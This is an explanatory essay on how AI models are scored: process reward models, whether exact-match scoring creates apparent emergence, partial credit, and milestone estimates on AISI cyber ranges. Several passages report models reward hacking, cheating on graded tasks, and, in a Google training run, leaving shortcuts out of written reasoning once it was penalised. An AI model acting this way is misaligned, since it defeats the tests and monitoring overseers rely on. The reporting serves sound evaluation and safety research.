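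Jia and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They prove that the best step score is the *advantage*, which is how much a step changes the chance of success compared with what the model would typically do. Scoring a step by the chance of success after it can mislead. In the example, a right step raises the chance from 0.9% to 1.2% and a wrong one cuts it to zero, so the advantage identifies the right step even though both chances are tiny. Measuring such small differences still takes very many completions.

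Labelling rules also cause errors. The instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) define a good step as one that is correct, fits the argument and can be verified with a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad even if it is correct. This rule makes labelling manageable, but it penalises the difficult steps in hard problems.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models also typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that a general language model prompted to criticise each step does better.

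### Training against the judge

A reward model is only an approximation, and reinforcement learning tends to find its errors. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit its quirks to score higher without reasoning any better. This is called *reward hacking*, and it also happens under outcome supervision, when a model passes the check without doing the task.

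Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on its most exploitable automatically graded tasks. The model went on to cheat at other graded tasks but behaved normally on requests that involved no grading. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for models from several other developers. Small cheating rates accumulate as step errors do. If the chances were independent, an agent that cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities.

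Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022 that process supervision should reduce the incentive to cheat, since a model gains nothing from manipulating an unrewarded outcome. They also warned that a model's written steps may not be the reasoning it uses. A training run that Google described when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 shows why this warning matters.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) is accompanied by an account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by counting hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions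 rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, the hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

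*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor a model's reasoning, because the company wants that reasoning to remain useful for spotting misbehaviour. The risk of making the reasoning less useful depends on the kind of step being trained. A wrong carry in a sum is wrong however the model words it, so marking it as an error rewards better arithmetic. But a model can leave a shortcut out of its written steps and still use it in the solution, and penalising the steps then rewards leaving it out.

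## Can all-or-nothing scoring make gradual progress look sudden?

A score that counts only flawless answers can stay near zero while models steadily improve, then climb steeply over one or two steps up in model size. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the scoring method could make several well-known examples of emergence disappear. They did not show that every sudden jump comes from the scoring method, or that anyone could have forecast one, although press coverage suggested both.

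### The jumps that researchers reported

GPT-3's arithmetic was the first famous case. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI gave the model 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. The next largest, with 13 billion, got two-digit addition and subtraction right half the time and every other type less than 10% of the time. Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation, since only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data. These scores came from prompts with worked examples, and without the examples the largest model got only 4% of four-digit additions right.

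Wei and colleagues collected eight such curves in 2022. Four came from BIG-bench, a set of over 200 tests, and the others included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On their full list, the size at which an ability appeared ranges from 40 million parameters, for eight-digit addition with written working, to 540 billion, for Word in Context. Ganguli and colleagues describe a similar pattern in programming. One family of Google models solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

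Much smaller models can now do simple addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 98.5% to 100% on it. On harder problems, written reasoning can matter as much as scale once did. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication with maximum reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning, where answers had to match to 15 significant digits.

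### What the 2022 paper said about scoring

Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look sudden, but they gave two reasons why it could not fully explain the jumps. The quality of intermediate steps also rose above chance suddenly, and many of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer in which errors could compound.

They also measured the loss on the correct answer for Google's LaMDA models on six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, this loss fell among models of up to 27 billion parameters, even though their scores were still near chance, so small models were improving in some way that the scores didn't show. But on three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve bent at the model size where the score began to rise sharply. And on three such tasks, measures that give credit for partly matching text jumped at the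 same point as exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues later objected that one measure of this type, ROUGE-L-Sum, is itself sharp. In their simulations, it dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%.

If compounding were the main cause of sudden jumps, multi-step tasks should jump most often. Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand and found that a fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks jumped. The highest shares were in categories such as analogical reasoning and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. Most categories had fewer than twenty tasks, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that compounding cannot explain every jump.

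### Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's model

For answers of several tokens, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, *N*:

loss = (*N* / *c*)^α

Here *c* is a constant and α is negative. With *p* = exp(−loss) as the chance of getting one token right, an answer of *L* tokens has an exact-match score of about *p*ᴸ, as the product rule implies, and

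token edit distance ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The power law is only an illustration, and the argument needs no more than a smooth fall in the loss. With *c* at 1 billion, α at −½ and five-token answers, the formulas give:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
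|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | below 0.001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same factor. A researcher who looked only at exact-match scores would see two models that cannot do the task, followed by three that do it increasingly well.

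Exact match equals exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^α), which is the curve for a single token with *c* multiplied by *L*^(1/|α|). All-or-nothing scoring therefore shifts the curve to larger models, 25 times larger in this example, without making it steeper on the logarithmic axis that researchers use for model size. The rise looks sudden because the smaller models are all on the flat part of the curve.

How steeply the score rises depends on how fast the loss on the task itself falls. By the formula, GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters would have required the loss on addition to fall 11-fold, while the loss on general text was expected to fall by about 18%. Either the model learned addition much faster than it learned text in general, or there was another threshold.

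One possible explanation is how the model picks its tokens. The formula assumes that the model samples each token according to its probabilities. If the model instead always writes its most probable token, it gets a digit wrong until the right digit becomes more probable than any wrong one, and after that it gets the digit right every time.

### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 sizes then publicly available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped on answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance on the same outputs improved gradually with model size. As the formulas predict, exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance rose roughly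 in proportion to it.

Since the outputs were identical, the difference in shape can only come from the scoring. But the comparison covers only four model sizes, and most of the rise in exact match happened in the 26-fold gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The result shows that the small models were making progress, but not how gradual progress was between those two sizes.

### How many questions a test needs

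A short test can also make a small ability look like no ability. A model that gets 0.1% of problems right has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

| Questions in the test | Chance that a model with 0.1% accuracy scores zero | Highest accuracy that still gives zero 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0.15% |
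| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, all four GPT-3 models did better than chance on both tasks, even under exact match, and accuracy improved steadily with model size. But a random guess at the sum of two four-digit numbers is right on the order of once in 10,000 attempts, so a model can be far above chance and still be useless for adding.

Test size explains less about OpenAI's original results, because 2,000 problems per operation were enough to detect an accuracy of a few tenths of a percent. Some BIG-bench tests were much smaller, and one of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had 32 questions. On 32 questions with two options each, a model that guesses will get at least 20 right about 11% of the time, which could look like the beginning of an ability.

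### Two metrics and 92% of the cases

Most of the other models on the list were not publicly available, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They used the benchmark creators' measure of suddenness, which is the difference between a model family's best and worst scores divided by the typical change from one size to the next. A family that scores 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% as its models get larger gets a 4, while one that scores 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 50% gets a 49.

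By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. In a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under four metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score stays at 0 as the probability of the correct one rises from 45% to 49%, and is 1 at 51%.

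Schaeffer and colleagues reason that a real ability should show up under every reasonable metric. The finding that 92% of jumps appear under those two metrics is weaker support for their argument than it looks, because the figure depends on how many tasks use them. If nine in ten tasks did, about nine in ten jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Several of the other metrics measure something narrow, such as gender bias, that few tasks need.

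They also point out that some jumps could be luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are many chances for a freak result. (The product is about 88,000 combinations, not the million that the paper gives.)

A better test changes only the metric. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the probability a model gives each answer and the true value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

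However, a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that on two-option questions a small model puts 99% on one option at random, and a larger one puts 50% on each. Neither can answer the questions, but the average squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in LaMDA's loss on three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which improved the average loss for both right and wrong options. The two averages separated only at the size where accuracy began to climb, so part of the smooth improvement on those tasks came from the models becoming less overconfident.

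### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Models that labelled handwritten characters showed the same pattern when the researchers gave credit only if every label in a sequence was correct.

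*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which each model has a continuous underlying score and the benchmark reports the probability that this score exceeds a threshold. Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

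A scoring threshold can create a jump on its own, but it does not always do so. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on unscrambling words, most of the curves rose smoothly with model size. Individual questions may become solvable at different sizes, which makes the average rise gradually. For the overall score to jump, many questions must become solvable at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

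### Some digits are harder than others

The formula *p*ᴸ treats errors as independent and equally likely on every token. Schaeffer and colleagues defend this as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. If errors cluster in the same answers, exact-match accuracy is higher than *p*ᴸ, and strict scoring distorts the curve less than the formula implies.

Unequal difficulty matters more. If each extra digit were as easy as the first three, GPT-3's 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition would imply about 75% on four digits and 69% on five. It actually scored 25.5% on four digits and 9% to 10% on five, so longer sums were harder per digit. The comparison is rough because some models write several digits as one token.

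*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, confidently predicted that 592 × 392 begins with a 2, though they probably could not do the multiplication. That digit is easy because rounding to 600 × 400 is enough to find it.

A model might get five digits of a six-digit answer right 99% of the time each, but the remaining digit right only 5% of the time. Its exact-match score is about 5%, yet it averages only about one mistake per answer, so it looks nearly competent when scored by edit distance. If a larger model gets the hard digit right 99% of the time too, exact match jumps to 94%. That jump comes from a specific skill that the smaller model lacked, rather than from strict scoring.

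### Is the strict score the one that matters?

Jason Wei replied to the criticism in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but he thinks people want exact match for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does not help test whether a model can add, and the amount of credit would be arbitrary.

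Edit distance can be an arbitrary way to measure how close an answer is. If the right answer is 10,000, it ranks 70,000 as closer than 9,999, because 70,000 has one wrong digit and 9,999 has every digit wrong, even though 70,000 is off by 60,000 and 9,999 is off by one.

Schaeffer and colleagues ask researchers who use exact match to consider how it transforms the error rate and to set enough questions, not to abandon it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise takes their argument to be about predictability rather than which metric is best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the choice of metric can also determine whether the gap between large and small models appears to be closing or widening, so analysts have to judge which metric suits their purpose. In the table of five-token answers, the gap between models with 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters is 24 points when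 scored per token and 65 points under exact match.

Wei's strongest example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the 2022 data, it beat direct answers only at around 100 billion parameters. The product rule can explain this without any artefact. Suppose a model gets 15% of problems right when it answers directly, and writing out the reasoning takes ten steps. At 80% accuracy per step, the written reasoning succeeds 11% of the time, which is worse than answering directly. At 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Accuracy per step improves gradually, but the change in which method works better is real, and users would notice it.

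Barak makes the same point about reasoning in general, because it also requires a model to get several things right in a row. He accepts that many abrupt jumps disappear under a different metric, but concludes that not all emergence is a mirage.

### A smooth curve found afterwards

Schaeffer and colleagues describe progress under edit distance as predictable, but they drew that curve after they had the largest model's outputs, so it was not a forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper does not explain how to predict when abrupt improvements will come or which metrics will show them.

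Wei thinks a smooth measure becomes important if researchers can use it to predict a larger model's strict score from smaller models. In 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The falling loss on the BIG-bench tasks showed that small models were improving, but his team could not tell from it when the scores would rise. He also cites a transliteration task on which even the loss has a large kink.

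He gives a similar answer to the objection that any curve would be smooth with enough model sizes between the points. Even if so, the strict score is flat below the threshold, so extending the line would not predict the later rise. He also argues that the logarithmic axis does not create the effect, since the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic performance between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear one.

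Barak raises a more basic difficulty. To calculate a jump in advance, a researcher has to know which simpler parts make up the task, and often nobody knows this until someone has solved it. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute cannot. According to slides for a Stanford reading group (2026), the argument also depends on a scaling law, and many of the capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of single-token probabilities.

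### From the paper to the slogan

The evidence in the 2023 paper supports only the claim that, with the models' outputs held fixed, the choice of metric can create or remove a jump, as happened in GPT-3's arithmetic and on some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that earlier claims of emergence "might likely be a mirage". Elsewhere they go further and call the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible", which their evidence does not establish.

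The stronger version of the claim spread to the press, where Vice ran the headline *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers*. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper an outstanding paper award. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, told readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Researchers have since found jumps under continuous measures too, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports.

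The paper also doesn't provide everything needed to support Schaeffer's reassurance. To predict an ability, someone has to test for it in smaller models with a measure that registers partial progress, and has to know what level of that measure corresponds to success. Wei points out that nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows all the abilities that existing models have.

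## What does partial credit show, and when does it mislead?

Partial credit can show that models are improving long before any of them completes a task, but it is a poor guide to how often they will complete it. On a 32-step test that the UK government runs for AI agents, the average number of steps completed rose from under 2 to nearly 10 between August 2024 and February 2026, but no agent finished. In April 2026 a new model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody could have predicted from the step counts when an agent would first finish.

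### Ways to score part of an answer

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a known correct answer, and it can improve while other scores are still zero. But it measures only one wording of one solution. A model that assigns 95% probability to each token of a 200-token solution would write exactly that solution about once in 28,500 attempts, yet it might solve the problem every time with different wording or a different method.

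Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 using edit distance, which measures how closely an answer resembles the correct one. This is useful for the digits of a sum but much less useful for an argument or a program, where one wrong character can matter more than fifty others.

Step accuracy can be measured in two ways. One is the chance of getting a step right when everything before it was right. Sinha and colleagues used the other for their running totals, scoring each step on its own, even after a mistake.

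For longer work, evaluators often count the milestones a run reaches along a fixed path, or award points from a rubric of weighted criteria. The two methods can overlap. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of long command-line jobs, splits each job into subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1, and takes the weighted average. Some subtasks are marked right or wrong, while others can earn a fraction. For example, a reproduced measurement loses marks the further it is from the true value.

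### A three-step example

Suppose an agent attempts a three-step task 100 times. It gets step 1 right in 80 runs. In 60 of those it also gets step 2 right, and in 48 of those it gets step 3 right, so it completes 48% of its attempts. There are three reasonable ways to calculate its accuracy on each step, and multiplying them gives three different forecasts:

| Accuracy measured | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Forecast of task success |
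|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given a correct start | 80% | 75% | 80% | 48% |
| Over all runs, where an early failure also fails every later step | 80% | 60% | 48% | 23% |
| Over all runs, judging each step on its own | 80% | 70% | 68% | 38% |

The top row is correct because the denominators cancel in 80/100 × 60/80 × 48/60, leaving 48/100. The middle row is too low because it counts a failure at step 1 three times.

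The bottom row assumes that the agent carries on after a mistake and then gets half of its later steps right. The forecast is too low in this case because the runs that have already gone wrong lower the success rate on later steps. It could also be too high. If the agent's mistake were to skip the difficult part, it might get every later step right, and the same calculation would forecast 56%.

Multiplying the accuracies in the top row always gives the success rate of the runs they came from, so the product is a forecast only if someone applies the accuracies elsewhere, such as to a new set of tasks. That is risky because the 60 runs that reached step 3 correctly are probably the easier cases. Their 80% accuracy on step 3 may not hold for the other 40 runs, even if those runs started step 3 with no earlier errors.

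The same choice arises when a program has to run before anyone can judge it. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ask models to write code that builds working machines in a simulated 3D world. By default they average the quality scores over all programs, including those that crash, and they separately report the average over only the programs that run. If a crash scores zero, a model whose programs run half the time and earn 8 out of 10 when they do averages 4 by the default method and 8 by the other. A model whose programs always run and earn 6 ranks higher by the default method but lower by the other.

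Peng and colleagues also had a strong model repair the technical errors in the crashed programs without changing their intended design. Many more programs then ran, but the quality scores rose only modestly, so most of the crashed programs had not contained good machine designs.

### Two scores for the same runs

Li and colleagues gave 17 models one attempt at each of 46 jobs, with a limit of 90 minutes. Of the 782 runs, about 25 earned full marks. Another 25 or so scored at least 0.95, which Li and colleagues also count as a pass, and 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Ten of the models never earned full marks, so a score that counts only full marks could not rank those ten against each other.

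Partial credit clearly separated some of those models. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both failed every job even at the 0.95 threshold, but Kimi averaged 0.25, with a best run of 0.94, while Grok averaged 0.10. Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit is necessary for ranking models on work this hard, and they are right for gaps of that size. But the four models that passed exactly one job averaged between 0.27 and 0.32, and with a single attempt at each job, differences that small may well be chance.

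Rankings by pass rate and by average score also disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. Two strong agents rank in opposite orders on the two measures in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators. *OSWorld 2.0* sets agents 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim across several websites, and scores each on about 27 checkpoints. The tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

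The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The completion rate cannot be calculated from the partial credit alone. If the agent had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed a task about once in 11 million attempts. It actually completed about one in five because it finished some tasks and made little progress on others.

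*OSWorld 2.0* argues that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion, yet its own comparison of the best agents suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and earned about 10% more partial credit, but completed over 50% more tasks. More worryingly, none of the agents compared completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, though their partial scores on these tasks stayed high.

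Partial credit also depends more on the grader than full passes do. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, had two models grade 25 conversational tasks, with eight attempts at each. Claude Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both graders. Opus also had the highest average score under one grader, but Google's Gemini led under the other, 0.571 to 0.566.

### Thirty-two steps

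The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes both kinds of score for its *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack. An attack on the main range is a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each run completes before the agent uses up a fixed token budget.

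The table combines results from three reports. The results at 10 million tokens are from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at 100 million are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The rest are from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

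| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

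The curve for average steps completed is clearly smoother than the one for full completions. At a fixed budget, the average rose almost sixfold over eighteen months while the completion count stayed at zero. The average can still jump, and at 100 million tokens it rose by six steps in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Completions are also noisy. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, two equally good models could get 3 and 6 completions by luck.

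Agents completed fewer runs than their average step counts would suggest. If agents were equally likely to get stuck at every step, an agent averaging 16 steps would complete 22% of runs, one averaging 17 steps 25%, 22 steps 46% and 28.5 steps 80%. The actual completion rates were 0%, 10%, 30%, and 60% to 70%. Ten runs are too few to make much of any one gap, but all four gaps are in the same direction, as they would be if a few steps were unusually hard.

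Other evidence fits this. At a constant rate, about a third of Opus 4.6's longer runs would have passed step 22, but no run by any of the seven models in AISI's first report did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that the curve alone can't show whether the model lacks the skill for that step or can't keep a long plan going.

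The token budget affects results almost as much as the model does. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a single score, whether strict or partial, does not show which budget was used. A comparison of successive models is fair only if each had the same budget, and even then it may understate the ability of models that make better use of extra tokens.

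### Estimating a success rate too small to observe

Safety researchers sometimes want to know whether an agent could do something dangerous one time in a thousand. Running the whole task often enough to find out may be too expensive. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a shortcut, the *milestone method*, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain and test:

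1. Divide the task into milestones that an agent has to reach in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, start the agent from a state in which all the earlier ones are complete. This can come from a solution that a person wrote or from one of the model's own successful runs.
3. Run the agent many times from that state and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. Multiply these success rates.

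This is the top row of the three-step example, except that the agent is given a correct start every time instead of having to reach one itself. The gain in precision can be large. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a longer write-up of the same project, works through a task with two milestones. The agent reaches each one time in 20, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts. A hundred full runs would most likely contain no success, and about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. A hundred runs at each milestone cost about the same and give an estimate with a variance 9.5 times lower.

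Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete often enough to measure directly. They chose tasks with a strict sequence, which should favour the method, and ran each one 100 times from the beginning and 100 times per milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the milestone estimates were close to the true success rates, averaging 44% across the ten tasks compared with 46%.

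When only the final answer counted, as it usually would in practice, the true success rates averaged 58%. The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. The true rate was typically about a third higher than the estimate. The gap was widest on two tasks. In a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, the agent succeeded 79% of the time against an estimate of 39%. On the hardest task, it succeeded in 3 of 100 runs against an estimate of 0.1%, a thirtyfold difference that rests on only three successes.

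For a dangerous ability, underestimating the success rate is worse than overestimating it, because an evaluator who wants to show that an agent almost never succeeds will get a number that is too reassuring. Researchers don't know how large the error is for truly rare successes, because they can only check the method on tasks that agents complete fairly often.

This happens because an agent can reach the goal without following the evaluator's path. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* lists ways this happened or could happen. An agent can complete some milestones in either order, such as installing software and signing up for a service. It can also skip a milestone and guess, as in a task where the next stage had only 12 possible answers. In a problem about running speeds, the model worked in marathons per hour when the evaluators expected kilometres per hour.

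The starting states can also cause errors. On the hardest of the ten tasks, only 7 of 100 runs reached the first milestone. The work in all seven was poor, and the agent did badly when it continued from that work. Starting the second milestone from a person's solution instead raised the estimate for the whole task from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate was 1% under the strict grading that the method assumes.

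Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback for milestones that an agent never reaches. At each step, a human expert looks at several next actions suggested by the model and picks the first useful one. The further down the list that action is, the more the estimated chance of success falls. Each step at least halves the estimate, even if the model's first suggestion was fine, so ten obvious actions in a row cut it to under 0.1%. On a trivial doubling task that the model completed 96% of the time, this procedure gave an estimate of 0.4%.

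### What a row of zeros can rule out

Two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit on their chance of success of less than 1 in 2,700 per attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record shows about an agent that can keep trying.

An agent's chance of eventually completing a task depends on how much progress each failure destroys. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would still fail forty times in a row 2.5% of the time, so a cautious evaluator who sees forty failures has to allow for a chance that high. At 8.8%, four successes in a row come about once in 16,600 tries. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each attempt at a milestone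 separately. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Many real tasks are closer to the second case, since files stay on a disk and accounts stay open.

Both figures assume that the agent does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, which the test doesn't check. They also assume that success at different milestones doesn't share a hidden cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent has a 10% chance of adopting an approach that gets it past both, and otherwise fails at both. It completes the task 10% of the time, but testing each milestone separately would give 10% for each, and multiplying these gives an estimate of 1%.

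The estimate also depends on how many milestones the evaluator chooses. With the starting assumptions that Phuong and colleagues used, an agent that fails a milestone in all ten attempts has an average estimated chance of 1 in 12 of passing it. The estimated chance of passing two such milestones is 1 in 144, and for four it is 1 in 20,736. Each extra milestone that the agent fails makes the task look less feasible, which is justified only if the agent has to pass all of them.

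### Credit for the wrong things

Steps are rarely the same size. In AISI's first report, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours it then thought the whole task required, or 43%. The early steps were quicker, so the count overstated how much of the work the agent had done. Li and colleagues guard against a similar problem by giving most of the weight to harder, hidden checks and little to the simple ones an agent can see.

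The opposite problem occurs when a single step decides the outcome. UK AISI / CAISI also used a set of 41 tasks, each scored by a series of increasingly serious milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached the final milestone, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The overall score is therefore misleading for anyone concerned about the final milestone.

If a model gets stuck on an early step, its score also doesn't measure its ability on later steps. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, which ended in an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so its score was not evidence that it would do badly on the industrial part. In later AISI tests, a newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

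Agents can also earn points for work that doesn't help. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the places along the way, a driving route also earns credit. The benchmark's developers search for such loopholes by hand and with coding agents that try to exploit them. They also look for rigid checks that reject good work over harmless formatting differences.

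When there are several ways to reach a goal, it is hard to avoid both errors. *OSWorld 2.0* scores only the final state of the computer, not the order of the agent's steps. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on computational biology, compares an agent's output with the results in a published paper. An agent that chose a different but valid method could get a low score, so the instructions prescribe the method. This makes the marking fair, but the test doesn't measure whether an agent can decide which analysis to do.

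### Choosing a score

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, or whether it can already do something dangerous, needs to know how often it completes the whole task. Evaluations should report the number of attempts and the token budget alongside this rate, because a few failures can't rule out a modest success rate.

While every model still fails the full task, the number of steps completed at a fixed budget is more informative than the success rate, especially if the evaluator weights steps by how long each takes a person. It also helps to publish a list of the steps where runs stop. An average of 16 steps could mean that runs end at many different points or that nearly all of them end at the same obstacle, and these would lead to very different expectations about the next model. For small models that can't produce any part of a correct answer, token probability may be the only score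 that changes.

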